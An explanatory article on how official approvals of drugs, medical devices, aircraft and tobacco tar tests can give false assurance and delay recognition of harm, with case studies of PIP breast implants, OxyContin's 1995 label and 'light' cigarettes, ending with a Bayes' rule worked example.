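# When official approval becomes false assurance and slows recognition of harm

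## What an official approval establishes, and when it becomes false assurance

An official approval is a decision that a company may sell a product, or that people may use it. A government agency usually makes the decision, but sometimes a private body does so under powers from the government. Drugs, aircraft, medical implants and many building materials need approval before they reach the market, and comparable decisions are starting to appear for AI systems. A patient cannot run a clinical trial and a passenger cannot inspect an airliner's wiring, so both rely on the approval, and most of the time this serves them well.

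An approval occasionally slows the discovery of a harm. A doctor who sees an odd reaction may look for another cause because the drug has passed its tests, and an official who vouched for a product may be reluctant to doubt it. In these cases the approval has created false assurance, which is confidence in a product's safety that the evidence behind the approval does not support.

The procedure is much the same across industries. The maker applies and supplies most of the evidence, often from tests it designed and paid for. Reviewers read the file, may ask for more data or inspect the factory, and then decide. Approval means only that they judged the product acceptable for a stated use, on the evidence they had at the time. Reviewers who approve a drug for short-term pain in adults are not claiming that it is safe for children or for adults who take it for ten years, and it may be dangerous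 for either group.

### Four kinds of approval

According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally required a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before approving it, generally in at least two well-controlled clinical trials. Most of these pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to researchers whose work The Hospitalist reported. Trials this small and short reveal common, early harms but miss rare or slow ones. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) of including no cases. If half a million people then take the drug, about 50 of them will develop liver failure.

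Many medical devices reach the American market by a different route, called clearance. The maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to an older one already legally on sale, often without a clinical trial. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* argues that resemblance to an approved device is the wrong test, since some devices met that standard and then failed in use. Clearance by similarity carries forward whatever people failed to notice about the older device. If that device was also cleared this way, the last one tested thoroughly on patients may be several generations back.

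An aircraft regulator issues a type certificate for a design once the manufacturer shows, through calculation, ground tests and flight tests, that it meets published airworthiness standards. Each aircraft built to the design then needs its own certificate. No regulator has the staff to check every calculation, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to make many of the findings on its behalf. This arrangement drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. A type certificate's coverage depends on the standards and on the assumptions in the tests, so a failure that neither the rule-writers nor the engineers imagined can get through certification untested.

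Medical devices sold in Europe need a CE mark, which toasters and toys also carry, though the requirements for implants are stricter. At the time of the breast-implant scandal described below, manufacturers could get the mark from any of 70 to 80 "notified bodies", most of them private companies and some with only one or two employees. A 2011 review in the *European Heart Journal*, cited by Insurance Journal, found that this encouraged manufacturers to shop around for the least troublesome certifier. In a survey of manufacturers by Stanford researchers, high-risk devices took an average of 11 months to reach the market in Europe, compared with 54 months to get through the FDA. The extra time presumably made some devices safer but also delayed patients' access to useful ones, so slower approval is not automatically better.

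### Three conditions for false assurance

An approval gives false assurance when it raises people's confidence in a product's safety more than the evidence behind the approval warrants, so that they recognise the harm later than they otherwise would have.

The condition about confidence can fail, because an approval from an agency that nobody trusts changes no one's behaviour. The condition about evidence depends on whether the evidence supports what people come to believe, so even good evidence can fail it. For example, a careful six-month trial is sound evidence about six months of use but very little evidence about ten years.

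Delay is the hard part to establish, because it depends on when people would otherwise have recognised the harm. The more useful comparison is with a world in which the product went on sale but everyone took the approval to mean only what its evidence supported. Nobody can observe that world, so the evidence for delay is always indirect. Comparing with a world in which the approver refused the product is less useful, because nobody there would have used it or been harmed by it, and every dangerous product would then count as a case of false assurance.

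The most direct evidence of false assurance is a record of someone who had reason to check a product but did not because it was approved. Such records are rare outside court cases and public inquiries.

Comparisons between countries are easier to find, but they are also easier to misread. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* looks at 185 new medicines that the European Medicines Agency approved from 2001 to 2010. Regulators in France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom issued warnings about, or withdrew, 53 of them. All four acted on only 17 of the 53. The French regulator issued at least one warning for 50 medicines and the Spanish regulator for 21. All of these medicines had the same European approval, so the approval cannot explain the gap. How soon the public hears of a harm depends a good deal on which regulator is monitoring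 the medicine, so differences between regulators have to be ruled out before a delay can be blamed on an approval.

Researchers can also compare products whose makers had different duties to look for harm. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early based on surrogate markers, which are measurements such as tumour shrinkage used in place of outcomes patients care about, such as survival. The studies that the FDA required after approval included safety analyses for 13 of the drugs. Of these, 12 later had a safety action such as a new warning, compared with 24 of the other 39. The researchers suggest that actively searching for harm helps to find it. That may well be right, but the sample is small, and the FDA may have asked for safety analyses of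 drugs it already suspected had safety problems.

*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* examines a selected group of very serious reactions. Doctors first described them in journals a median of 7.5 years after FDA approval. Of 13 FDA warnings, six came in the same year as the first published report and four in the year after. In this group, most of the delay between approval and warning therefore came before anyone published a report. These dates can't establish whether trust in the approval kept doctors from looking during those years, because a rare reaction needs years of use before enough cases accumulate.

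### Probative blindness and risk laundering

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe a closely related failing in safety engineering. They observe that safety activities may provide assurance "even where such assurance is unwarranted", and they call this probative blindness. "Probative" is a legal term for evidence that tends to prove something. They find the failing both in hindsight, through accident investigations, and in daily safety work. They aim to describe it in a way that helps organisations examine how much their current safety activities prove.

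A pass is informative only to the extent that a dangerous product would probably have failed. Suppose five of 100 products are dangerous and a check passes every safe one. If the check catches four of the five dangerous products, 96 products pass and one of those is dangerous, so a pass has cut the risk from 5% to about 1%. If the check catches none of them, all 100 products receive the same certificate and the risk is still 5%.

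Bishop (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, said a lecture on probative blindness was about people who ignore contrary evidence or do not seek it. He thought the idea might apply to the 787. Another member of the list, Matthew Squair, had argued that the 787 team and the FAA misunderstood what their testing could show. Bishop's wording treats probative blindness as a fault of attitude. Rae and Alexander's later definition is more useful because it does not require such a fault, and conscientious people can carry out a check that has no chance of finding the problem.

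Probative blindness is a flaw in a check, and it can occur without any official approval, as in a company's internal audit. It doesn't always cause harm. It leads to false assurance when an approver relies on the flawed check, other people rely on the approver, and a real danger therefore goes unnoticed for longer.

Risk laundering means passing a risk through an approval so that it looks accepted and nobody answers for it. It concerns responsibility more than knowledge, since the people involved may be well aware of the risk. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) describes something close to this. Some safety documents work as "enabling devices" that get a job past an organisational obstacle, such as a contract clause, even when they have little connection to the actual danger of the work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan,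 2026) similarly warns that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, could become "paper safety", a rubber-stamping exercise, when applied to the most capable AI models.

### Errors of action and errors of omission

An approval can end badly without having been a mistake, and scholars disagree about where to draw the line. In *When Public Health Goes Wrong*, Bavli (2023) defines a public health error as an action or omission by officials that has substantially worse consequences for the population's health than an alternative they could have chosen. Approving a faulty drug is an error of commission, and failing to respond adequately to evidence of its side effects is an error of omission. Officials may or may not be to blame for either kind of error.

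Scholars disagree about that last point. David Holtgrave, a public health scholar whom Bavli discusses, counts only negligent acts and omissions as errors. De Ville and Novick replied that officials can make errors even when nobody could have decided better with the knowledge of the day. Bavli sides with them, and his main example is the low-dose radiation that doctors used between about 1910 and 1960 to treat acne, ringworm and other minor conditions. The best science of the time supported it. In the early 1970s, epidemiologists confirmed that people treated as children and young adults were developing brain tumours and thyroid cancer at an alarming rate.

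The harm from radiation treatment took decades to recognise, but much of that delay would have occurred even without misplaced confidence, because the tumours appeared only when the patients had grown up.

False assurance usually involves both kinds of error, one after the other. An approver makes a decision, and the confidence it creates then leads to years of omissions, in which people don't follow up reports or see a need for inspections. The original decision need not have been wrong. An agency can reasonably approve a drug on six months of data, and false assurance can still arise if doctors and officials later treat the approval as proof of long-term safety.

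### Testing the definition on hard cases

When doctors discover a rare side effect after approval and the regulator acts on it at once, patients have been harmed, but the harm was not recognized late, so the case does not meet the definition of false assurance. This agrees with Carpenter and Ting, two political scientists who study the FDA. In a 2005 passage that Bavli quotes, they wrote that if the trials could not have detected the effect and the regulators acted promptly, "it might be argued that no error has been made". Bavli objects that a test built on blame leaves them unable to say whether Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks, was an error at all. Under his own test, which is based on the outcome, whether there was an error depends on whether a substantially better choice existed.

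Cases in which the maker deceives the certifier are harder to classify. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in southern France, sold breast implants across Europe under a CE mark from TÜV Rheinland, a private German notified body. Surgeons put substandard PIP silicone implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world. In December 2011 the French government advised 30,000 women to have theirs removed, because the implants ruptured unusually often and might contain industrial-grade silicone. According to Insurance Journal, TÜV audited the manufacturing process once a year, announcing each visit some weeks ahead. It relied on PIP to disclose any change of material, and otherwise assumed that nothing had changed. Two French laboratories had tested implants, one of them only for mechanical properties such as resistance to rupture. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that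 the company had hidden the paperwork for large purchases of unauthorised raw materials.

An audit on those terms could hardly have detected a secret change of silicone. The factory would probably have passed whether or not it was honest. The mark therefore raised confidence more than the evidence warranted, which is a clear case of probative blindness. The fraud explains why the evidence was bad, but it does not excuse a method that worked only if the manufacturer was honest.

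Some evidence suggests that the certificate also delayed recognition of the harm. In June 2000, after PIP had applied to sell implants in the United States, the FDA published a warning letter about the company. Its inspection had found that PIP failed to investigate implants that deflated and failed to report more than 120 complaints. The FDA rejected the application. An inspector who looked into complaints could therefore find serious trouble at PIP more than a decade before the French advice to remove implants. But the FDA was examining saline implants, so its letter doesn't prove that it would have uncovered the fraud in the silicone ones. The French regulator, AFSSAPS, later said it could not be sure whether anyone there had seen the letter. It also said that regulatory attention belonged on TÜV, which suggests that it relied on the certifier, though it said this after the scandal broke,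 when it had a strong reason to shift blame. PIP's deceit alone would have delayed recognition by some years under any system. The certificate probably made the delay longer, but it is impossible to say by how much.

PIP is also an example of risk laundering. AFSSAPS said that the manufacturer was responsible and that the focus should be on TÜV. TÜV answered that it had audited only the process and that the laboratories had tested the implants. COFRAC, the French body that authorised the laboratories, said it could not guarantee their results. Each statement may have been accurate, but together they meant that no one had vouched to the women for what was inside the implants.

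A regulator can also err because it has grown too close to the industry it oversees. Bavli lists ties between government and industry among the mechanisms that produce errors, though he does not think they always involve bad faith. Health Canada depends partly on drug companies for safety information once a drug is on the market, so a company that obscures the evidence can mislead officials acting in good faith. Bavli also says Health Canada erred in its slow and inadequate correction of misleading information in its product monograph for the opioid OxyContin. Such capture explains why a regulator erred, and false assurance is the effect of that error on everyone else. A captured agency does the most damage while people still trust it, because they act on its decisions.

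A risk that the approver discloses and the user accepts falls outside the definition. In 2013 the maker of Iclusig (ponatinib), a leukaemia drug, suspended its marketing in the United States because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* reports that the drug returned two months later because its benefits outweighed the danger for a narrow group of patients. A clot is still a terrible side effect for a patient who takes the drug today, but her doctor knows to watch for it. If an agency instead accepts a danger on the public's behalf and records its reasons in a file that no user will read, users may well believe the product is safer than the agency does, and the risk is partly laundered.

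### How often approved drugs turn out to carry new risks

The best counts of safety problems found after approval are for drugs. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues, 2017) covers all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. It counts as a safety event any withdrawal for safety reasons, any new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and any FDA safety communication. Such events affected 32% of the products. Medical Xpress (2017) reported 123 events over a median follow-up of 11.7 years: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

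Events were more frequent among biologics, psychiatric drugs, drugs with accelerated approval and drugs that the FDA approved close to its legal deadline for a decision. But in the same study, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest (incidence rate ratio 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.87), so hasty review may not explain the pattern. Deadline pressure may do more harm than speed, or the quickest reviews may have gone to the drugs with the clearest evidence. The association is consistent with either explanation.

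The share depends heavily on what one counts. Mooghali and colleagues included ordinary additions to the "warnings and precautions" part of the label, and found a safety action for 36 of their 52 cancer drugs, at a median of 2.2 years. Only six of the 52 got a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. Among drugs for rare diseases, *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* puts the share with any safety-related label change at 69.2% and the share with a serious one at 14.5%. Withdrawal is rarer still. In Canada, companies or regulators withdrew 22 of the 528 new drugs approved from 1990 through 2009, 19 of them for safety reasons, according to *How safe are new drugs?*

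The Downing study shows that for about a third of new drugs, the FDA learned something after approval that was serious enough to announce. But none of these figures measures how often approval gave false assurance. A boxed warning in the fifth year may mean that the regulator ignored a danger for four years, or that doctors noticed a one-in-10,000 reaction about as soon as anyone could have. The figures also leave out harms that nobody has recognised yet, which would include the worst cases of false assurance.

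## Claims on approved labels: the case of OxyContin

In the United States, a prescription drug comes with a label, also called a package insert, that explains whom the drug is for, how to use it and its risks. The FDA approves the whole text before the drug goes on sale. Dan Spyker, a former FDA medical officer, said in Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2019) that companies and the agency fight over the package insert more than anything else, and that the FDA can insist on any wording it wants.

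Advertisements get much less scrutiny. The law generally prevents the FDA from requiring approval of an advertisement before it runs, so companies send in their material when they start using it. In 2001 the agency received about 34,000 pieces of promotional material, according to *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. In 2002 the FDA had 39 staff positions to oversee the promotion of every drug on the market.

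A doctor who sees a claim on a label can reasonably assume that a government reviewer has weighed it. The label also helps the company. Bavli points out that the law lets a company use FDA-approved information in its promotion, so a sales representative who repeats the label takes much less legal risk than one who makes up a claim. Spyker recalled an industry saying, "if it ain't in the label it ain't in the launch". If a claim on the label is wrong, the sales force can spread it for years with the regulator's authority behind it. The best-known example is a single sentence about the painkiller OxyContin.

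### The sentence on the 1995 label

OxyContin is a tablet of oxycodone, an opioid about as addictive as morphine. Its maker, Purdue Pharma, designed it to release the drug slowly over 12 hours, so each tablet could hold more oxycodone than an ordinary pill. The FDA approved it in December 1995 for moderate to severe pain, based on two clinical trials. Its label included the claim that the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", meaning how likely people are to misuse it for its effects.

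*OxyContin* (Jenkins, 2002), the Senate testimony of the director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, gives the agency's reasons. The agency believed that OxyContin would not produce the sudden "rush" that people who abuse drugs want, because the body absorbs it slowly "when taken properly". The FDA also relied on the record of MS Contin, Purdue's slow-release morphine, which had been sold for years without significant reports of abuse.

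But people who abuse a drug don't usually take it as directed. Crushing an OxyContin tablet defeats the slow release and frees the oxycodone all at once. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* reports that by 1996 crushing a tablet was known to be able to extract 68% of the oxycodone. The 1995 label warned patients not to crush the tablets because they might absorb a toxic dose, so anyone who compared that warning with the sentence about abuse could have seen the problem.

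Accounts differ on how much of this the FDA understood. GAO reported that the agency did not recognise that people could dissolve the drug in water and inject it for an immediate high. Jenkins testified that the FDA knew that injecting a crushed tablet could kill, but did not expect the practice to become widespread.

MS Contin's record was also weaker evidence than it looked. In MS Contin's early years, Purdue promoted it for cancer pain, but it promoted OxyContin from the start for arthritis, injuries and other common conditions. A drug that goes mainly to cancer patients is less likely to reach people who would abuse it.

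Nobody had tested the label's claim on OxyContin itself. In a 2003 deposition, Purdue's former vice president of medical affairs, Robert Reder, said he recalled no studies of the drug's abuse potential, before or after approval. His reason was that OxyContin was in Schedule II, the most tightly controlled class of drugs that American doctors may prescribe, so the law already recognised that people might abuse it. That explains why Purdue saw no need to measure the danger, but it doesn't support the label's suggestion that the danger was lower than usual.

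### The dispute over who wrote it

The sentence saying that OxyContin was believed to be less open to abuse is absent from a draft label of December 1994 but appears in a draft from August 1995, as a tracked change in a version that Purdue sent back to the FDA. In March 1995, Purdue had received a report on focus groups it had commissioned in New Jersey, Connecticut and Texas. About 40 rheumatologists, surgeons and family doctors had discussed whether they would prescribe OxyContin for pain not caused by cancer, and none would use so strong a narcotic when such pain was moderate. The report advised Purdue to run clinical studies, because proof that the drug was less open to abuse could "dramatically" increase its long-term sales. Purdue did not run those studies before the launch.

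The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that marketing shaped the label. Reder testified that, as best he could recall, the FDA added the sentence on its own initiative. He also acknowledged writing the words "delayed absorption" in a draft, and thought he had done so while on the phone with the agency. Curtis Wright, who led the FDA's review, testified that he did not remember who wrote the sentence, and called it "an extremely weak statement about a class of drugs". Wright took a job at Purdue two years after leaving the FDA. A tracked change in a company's draft shows who typed the words but not who proposed them, because either side may type up what they agreed by phone.

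In Marketplace's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Response* (2017), Purdue says that the FDA suggested the sentence, that the focus groups had no influence on it, and that the FDA never required studies to support it. Jenkins defended the agency by saying that nobody had suggested that crushing and injecting the tablets would become common. The approval left a doubtful claim on the label, and neither the company nor the agency accepted responsibility for having checked it, which comes close to risk laundering.

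Who wrote the claim matters more for assigning blame than for explaining false assurance, because a doctor reading the label in 1997 saw an FDA-approved statement regardless.

### From the launch to the 2001 label

OxyContin went on sale in January 1996. According to depositions from sales representatives and doctors that Marketplace reviewed, Purdue's marketing relied on the sentence on the drug's approved label. Some representatives went beyond its wording. A Tennessee doctor said in an affidavit that a representative told him OxyContin was less addictive because of its formulation, and that she said her company had instructed her to tell him so. He disagreed, and a later visit in March 2000 ended in a shouting match. The representative testified that it wasn't her practice to discuss addiction.

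Purdue had 318 sales positions for OxyContin in 1996 and 671 in 2000, and a partner company, Abbott Laboratories, supplied at least 300 more. Prescriptions rose from about 317,000 in 1996 to 5.9 million in 2000. Most of the growth was in prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer, which increased from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002.

The FDA did object to some of the advertising. In May 2000 it wrote to Purdue about a journal advertisement that implied OxyContin had been studied in all types of arthritis. The objections that GAO and Jenkins describe concern arthritis and elderly patients, not the claim about abuse. The agency could hardly have called that claim unsupported while it remained on the approved label. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) later accused Purdue of deliberately minimising the risk of abuse. GAO agreed that the company had marketed the drug as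 having a low abuse liability, but noted that this claim came from the FDA-approved label.

Some treatment centres were seeing patients addicted to OxyContin as early as 1999, according to one press report that GAO cites. Purdue says it learned from the US Attorney for Maine in February 2000 that abuse was unexpectedly widespread. The FDA received its first reports of widespread abuse that year, and many more in 2001.

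In April 2001 FDA staff met with Purdue. Sharon Hertz, a medical reviewer at the agency, said the approved use was too broad and that a boxed warning might be appropriate. Purdue said it was willing to change the label, but worried that people would think OxyContin differed from other opioids, and asked the FDA to make the same request of other companies. Three months later the FDA approved a new label that added a boxed warning and removed the sentence about delayed absorption.

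| Subject | Label approved in 1995 | Label approved in July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Moderate to severe pain needing an opioid "for more than a few days" | Moderate to severe pain needing round-the-clock relief "for an extended period of time" |
| Delayed absorption | "believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug" | Sentence deleted |
| Comparison with morphine | Similar abuse liability | Same statement, moved into the boxed warning |
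| Addiction in treated patients | Rare if doctors use opioids legitimately | Reported to be rare, but no data to establish "the true incidence" |
| Crushed tablets | Could release "a potentially toxic dose" | Release "a potentially fatal dose" |

As the row on morphine shows, the 1995 label already contained an accurate statement of the risk alongside the reassuring one. The FDA had approved both statements, and Purdue's sales staff could choose which to repeat.

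### Health Canada's slower response

Health Canada approved OxyContin in 1996 and allowed the product monograph, the Canadian equivalent of the label, to describe the risk of misuse as low, according to *Pharmaceutical company responses to Canadian opioid advertising restrictions*. When the FDA deleted its sentence in 2001, Health Canada did not follow. Bavli found that the agency took more than ten years to update the monograph, and then only slightly revised the misleading parts. He attributes this partly to a belief at the agency that OxyContin misuse was an American problem, and partly to its habit of treating drug companies as partners in regulation.

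Testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, suggests another possible reason. An official explained that the regulator considers the risks to a drug's intended patients when it checks the label, and that a parallel set of rules deals with diversion and abuse. A regulator that divides the work this way can be satisfied with a label even as evidence of abuse mounts. In testimony on the same site, Craig Landau of Purdue defended the original text by arguing that a monograph represents what people know at the time. That may justify the text in 1996, but it doesn't explain why it stayed in place after 2001.

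In *On What Basis Did Health Canada Approve OxyContin in 1996?*, Pappin, Bavli and Herder (2022) re-examined the regulatory data on the drug. They called for Health Canada to disclose clinical trial data and how it interprets the trials, and questioned why the agency's role in the overdose crisis had received so little scrutiny.

Oxycodone-related deaths in Ontario rose by 416% between 1999 and 2004, according to *Perceptions of Community-Dwelling Patients and Their Physicians on OxyContin® Discontinuation*. That rise should not be attributed to the monograph alone, because Ontario's public drug plan began to cover OxyContin in 2000, which would have increased its use whatever the monograph contained.

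The two countries again made different decisions, this time about generic copies. In November 2012 Canada's health minister approved generic oxycodone, although every provincial and territorial health minister had urged her to at least delay. The FDA then barred generics in the United States, as CMAJ's *FDA ban of generic oxycodone calls into question Health Canada’s approval* (2013) reported.

### Whether the sentence caused harm and delay

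The case against the sentence is that its claim had no adequate support, that doctors believed it, and that their belief both led them to prescribe more and delayed recognition of the harm. The evidence gets weaker from the first point to the last.

It is close to settled that the claim lacked adequate support. Purdue's best reply is a list of studies from before the approval, which found that people prefer faster-acting drugs. One of them, by Brookoff in 1993, suggested that slow-release narcotics "may have a lower potential for abuse". These studies reasonably support a hypothesis about slow-release drugs in general. But several concerned sedatives such as diazepam (Valium), and none that Purdue cited tested OxyContin, let alone a crushed tablet containing an unusually large dose. FDA officials later told GAO that the wording was "unfortunate", though based on what was known about the product.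 Bavli argues that the sentence failed to meet the agency's requirement that labels be accurate and avoid implied claims without evidence.

It is harder to show that doctors believed the claim because it was on the label. Purdue evidently wanted them to believe it. In 2007 the company and three executives admitted that it had marketed OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse, "with the intent to defraud and mislead". The focus groups suggest that doctors would have welcomed such a claim, but the groups met before the drug was on sale. The Tennessee doctor heard the claim and rejected it. Brookoff's paper reported that some emergency departments already preferred slow-release painkillers because doctors thought people rarely abused them. The label would have confirmed what those doctors already believed. Official confirmation can still matter because it removes a reason to doubt,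 but this is a smaller effect than creating the belief.

*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on prescribing. It compares states that had "triplicate" programmes in 1996, when OxyContin was launched, with states that did not. A doctor in a triplicate state had to write each prescription for a Schedule II drug on a special three-copy form. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state monitoring agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the surveillance. California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had such programmes, and Purdue's focus-group report recommended promoting OxyContin only in other states.

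The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured the change in the overdose death rate after 1996 in states without triplicate forms, and subtracted the change in states with them. Before OxyContin was launched, overdose death rates followed similar trends in both groups but were higher in the triplicate states. Within a few years of the launch, they were higher in the non-triplicate states. By 2000, the supply of OxyContin per person was more than 2.5 times as high in the non-triplicate states as in the triplicate states.

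The non-triplicate states had an estimated 1.3 extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people in 1996–2000. Their actual rate was about 5.5, which was 31% higher than the roughly 4.2 expected without the extra exposure. The estimate grew to 4.5 extra deaths per 100,000 in 2001–2010 and 7.8 in 2011–2017, when heroin and fentanyl caused a growing share of deaths. From 1996 to 2017, these states would have had an estimated 34% fewer overdose deaths if they had been triplicate states at the launch.

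Several checks support a link to OxyContin. The supply of hydrocodone, a similar opioid that the forms did not cover for most of the period, was almost identical in the two groups. Suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease did not follow the same pattern, which counts against a general rise in despair as the explanation. Indiana and Michigan had dropped their triplicate programmes in 1994, and their overdose deaths rose like those of states that had never had one. Cautious habits left over from the forms therefore probably do not explain the gap, which the researchers attribute to marketing.

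The evidence for that conclusion is persuasive but partly indirect. The study had no state-by-state figures for Purdue's spending at the launch, so it relied on the company's internal plans and on records from 2013 to 2016, when payments to doctors for promoting OxyContin were 44% to 71% higher per person in the non-triplicate states. The forms also directly discouraged prescribing while they were in force. Powell (2025), in *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, extended the comparison to 2020 and found lasting effects among men and women and across education levels, but noted that the results do not rule out a contribution from demand for drugs.

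The study can't isolate the effect of the label, because it compares two groups of states that had the same one. It does show that the label's sentence about delayed absorption was not enough by itself to cause heavy prescribing, since doctors in Texas and California had the same label and prescribed far less OxyContin. It can't show whether Purdue's campaign would have worked as well without the sentence. But prescriptions for other oxycodone products also rose in the non-triplicate states, and many of those products, such as Percocet, don't have delayed absorption, which suggests that much of the campaign would have worked anyway. Purdue was promoting strong opioids in general as well as its own tablet, although some of the rise may have come from patients who moved from OxyContin to the other products.

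National sales are even less useful for judging the sentence's effect. Prescriptions grew by 69% in 2000, by 21% in 2001 and hardly at all in 2002. The sentence came off the label in the middle of that slowdown, but Purdue's free-prescription coupons and promotional videos also ended then, and the boxed warning, a DEA campaign and much bad publicity arrived at about the same time.

OxyContin is a case of false assurance only if approval delayed recognition of the harm, and the evidence for that is mostly circumstantial. The first reports of widespread abuse came about four years after the launch, and the label changed roughly a year and a half later. The FDA had expected OxyContin to be less attractive to abusers, which could plausibly have led it to look less hard for signs of abuse. Purdue had detailed records of which doctors were prescribing the drug and used them for marketing from the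 start, but it did not direct its sales force to look for signs of abuse until the autumn of 2002.

Other explanations could account for much of the delay. Few people took OxyContin in its first two years, and GAO found that the national data on drug abuse missed the rural areas where the abuse began and usually did not distinguish between brands. Formal plans for managing a drug's risks after approval did not exist when the FDA approved OxyContin, so the lack of one is not evidence that the agency was especially confident in this drug. Many of the people crushing tablets had no prescription, so their doctors, if they had any, would not have seen the problem whatever they believed about the label.

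The 1995 label also described addiction as rare when doctors use opioids legitimately. This statement may have mattered more for patients who became addicted under a doctor's care, because a doctor who accepted it had a reason to interpret a patient's demand for more pills as untreated pain. The 2001 label kept a version of the statement but added that nobody had the data to know.

OxyContin's approval therefore gave official backing to a claim that its evidence did not support, and the company used that backing to sell the drug. The backing probably made some doctors and officials slower to recognise abuse. The evidence does not show how much of the delay the claim caused, and the marketing would have done great harm even without it.

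### "Light" cigarettes and the official tar test

An officially endorsed claim can mislead even when the measurement behind it is accurate. In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, told cigarette companies that they could publish tar and nicotine figures if they used a standard method. A machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length, and a filter pad collected the tar. The companies sold brands with low readings as "light" or "low tar", although the FTC had approved only the method of measurement and never certified any cigarette as safe or defined "light".

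Manufacturers achieved many of the low readings by making tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine left the holes open, but smokers often cover them with their lips or fingers. Smokers also tend to puff harder or more often on a weaker cigarette to get the nicotine they want. A person could therefore take in about as much tar from a light cigarette as from a regular one. The test could not detect this because the machine puffed on every brand in the same way.

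The FTC understood part of the problem from the beginning. In 1967 it stated that the tests were not meant to determine how much tar any human smoker inhaled, but advertisements printed the numbers without that caveat beside them. In 1983 the agency concluded that the method understated the tar from one brand, Barclay, because smokers' lips blocked the air channels in its filter, but it kept the general method.

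A 2001 review by the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that decades of changes in cigarette design had reduced the overall burden of disease from smoking. It also found that many smokers had switched to low-tar brands out of concern for their health, some of them as a step towards quitting. For anyone who would otherwise have quit, the false reassurance could be fatal. Companies were already promoting the idea that less tar meant less danger in the 1950s, before the FTC's official test existed. The test made the comparison look scientific, and its numbers stayed in use long after researchers had learned how people actually smoke. The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008, 42 years after issuing it, and told companies to stop presenting their tar figures as endorsed by the agency.

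## Reliance: how much weight an approval should carry

Doctors who trusted OxyContin's label were using an approval for its intended purpose. Reliance means acting on an approval instead of doing one's own checks, and nobody can avoid it. The approver can demand a company's files, inspect its factory and hire specialists to read the results, which most users can't do. Thousands of doctors then don't have to repeat that work, and can spend their time on matters no regulator can settle, such as whether a drug suits a particular patient.

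Relying too little on approval also does harm. A patient who refuses an effective drug because she distrusts the agency that approved it may die of her disease. If everyone checked everything for themselves, most of their checks would be worse than official ones because they would have less information.

### Warranted and unwarranted reliance

An approval deserves weight to the extent that the approver's check could have found the danger in question. A hospital that buys an approved infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs into a vein at a set rate, can reasonably assume that somebody has tested whether the pump gives the right dose. But if the hospital connects the pump to its own software and nobody has tested the two together, the approval is almost no evidence about errors in the connection. The date of an approval also matters, because an approval given before a credible warning appeared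 doesn't take that warning into account.

How much people should rely on an approval also depends on their job. A building inspector is paid to examine a design, and other people count on him to do so. If he accepts the design because its materials have certificates, the building appears to have passed two checks when it has passed only one.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an approval should reassure people. The odds that a product is hazardous after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the product is hazardous, divided by its probability if the product is safe.

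Suppose companies submit 1,000 new products to a regulator and 100 of them, or 10%, have a serious hidden hazard. The review passes 95% of the safe products and catches 70% of the hazardous ones, so it approves 855 safe products and 30 hazardous ones. An approved product therefore has a 30 in 885 chance of being hazardous, or about 3.4%. That is about a third of the original risk, which justifies a fair amount of reliance on approval.

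Now suppose a warning arrives about one of the approved products, perhaps a cluster of similar injuries, and such a warning is ten times as likely when the hazard is real as when it is not. The odds of a hazard were 30 to 855 and are now 300 to 855, a probability of about 26%. The warning is still probably a false alarm, but a one-in-four chance of a serious hazard is a good reason to investigate.

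Someone who thinks the review catches 99% of hazardous products will be less alarmed by the same warning. She believes that only one hazardous product was approved alongside the 855 safe ones, so her estimate after approval is about 0.1%, and the warning raises it only to about 1.2%. She can make this mistake without being stubborn or careless, because she has applied the rule correctly but with the wrong catch rate.

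The review may also never have tested for this hazard. In that case the likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance of a hazard stays at 10% after approval, and the warning raises it to about 53%. The table shows how further warnings of the same strength change the result.

| Belief about the review | After approval | After one warning | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It catches 70% of hazardous products | 3.4% | 26% | 78% | 97% |
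| It catches 99% of hazardous products | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10% | 54% |
| It never tested for this hazard | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

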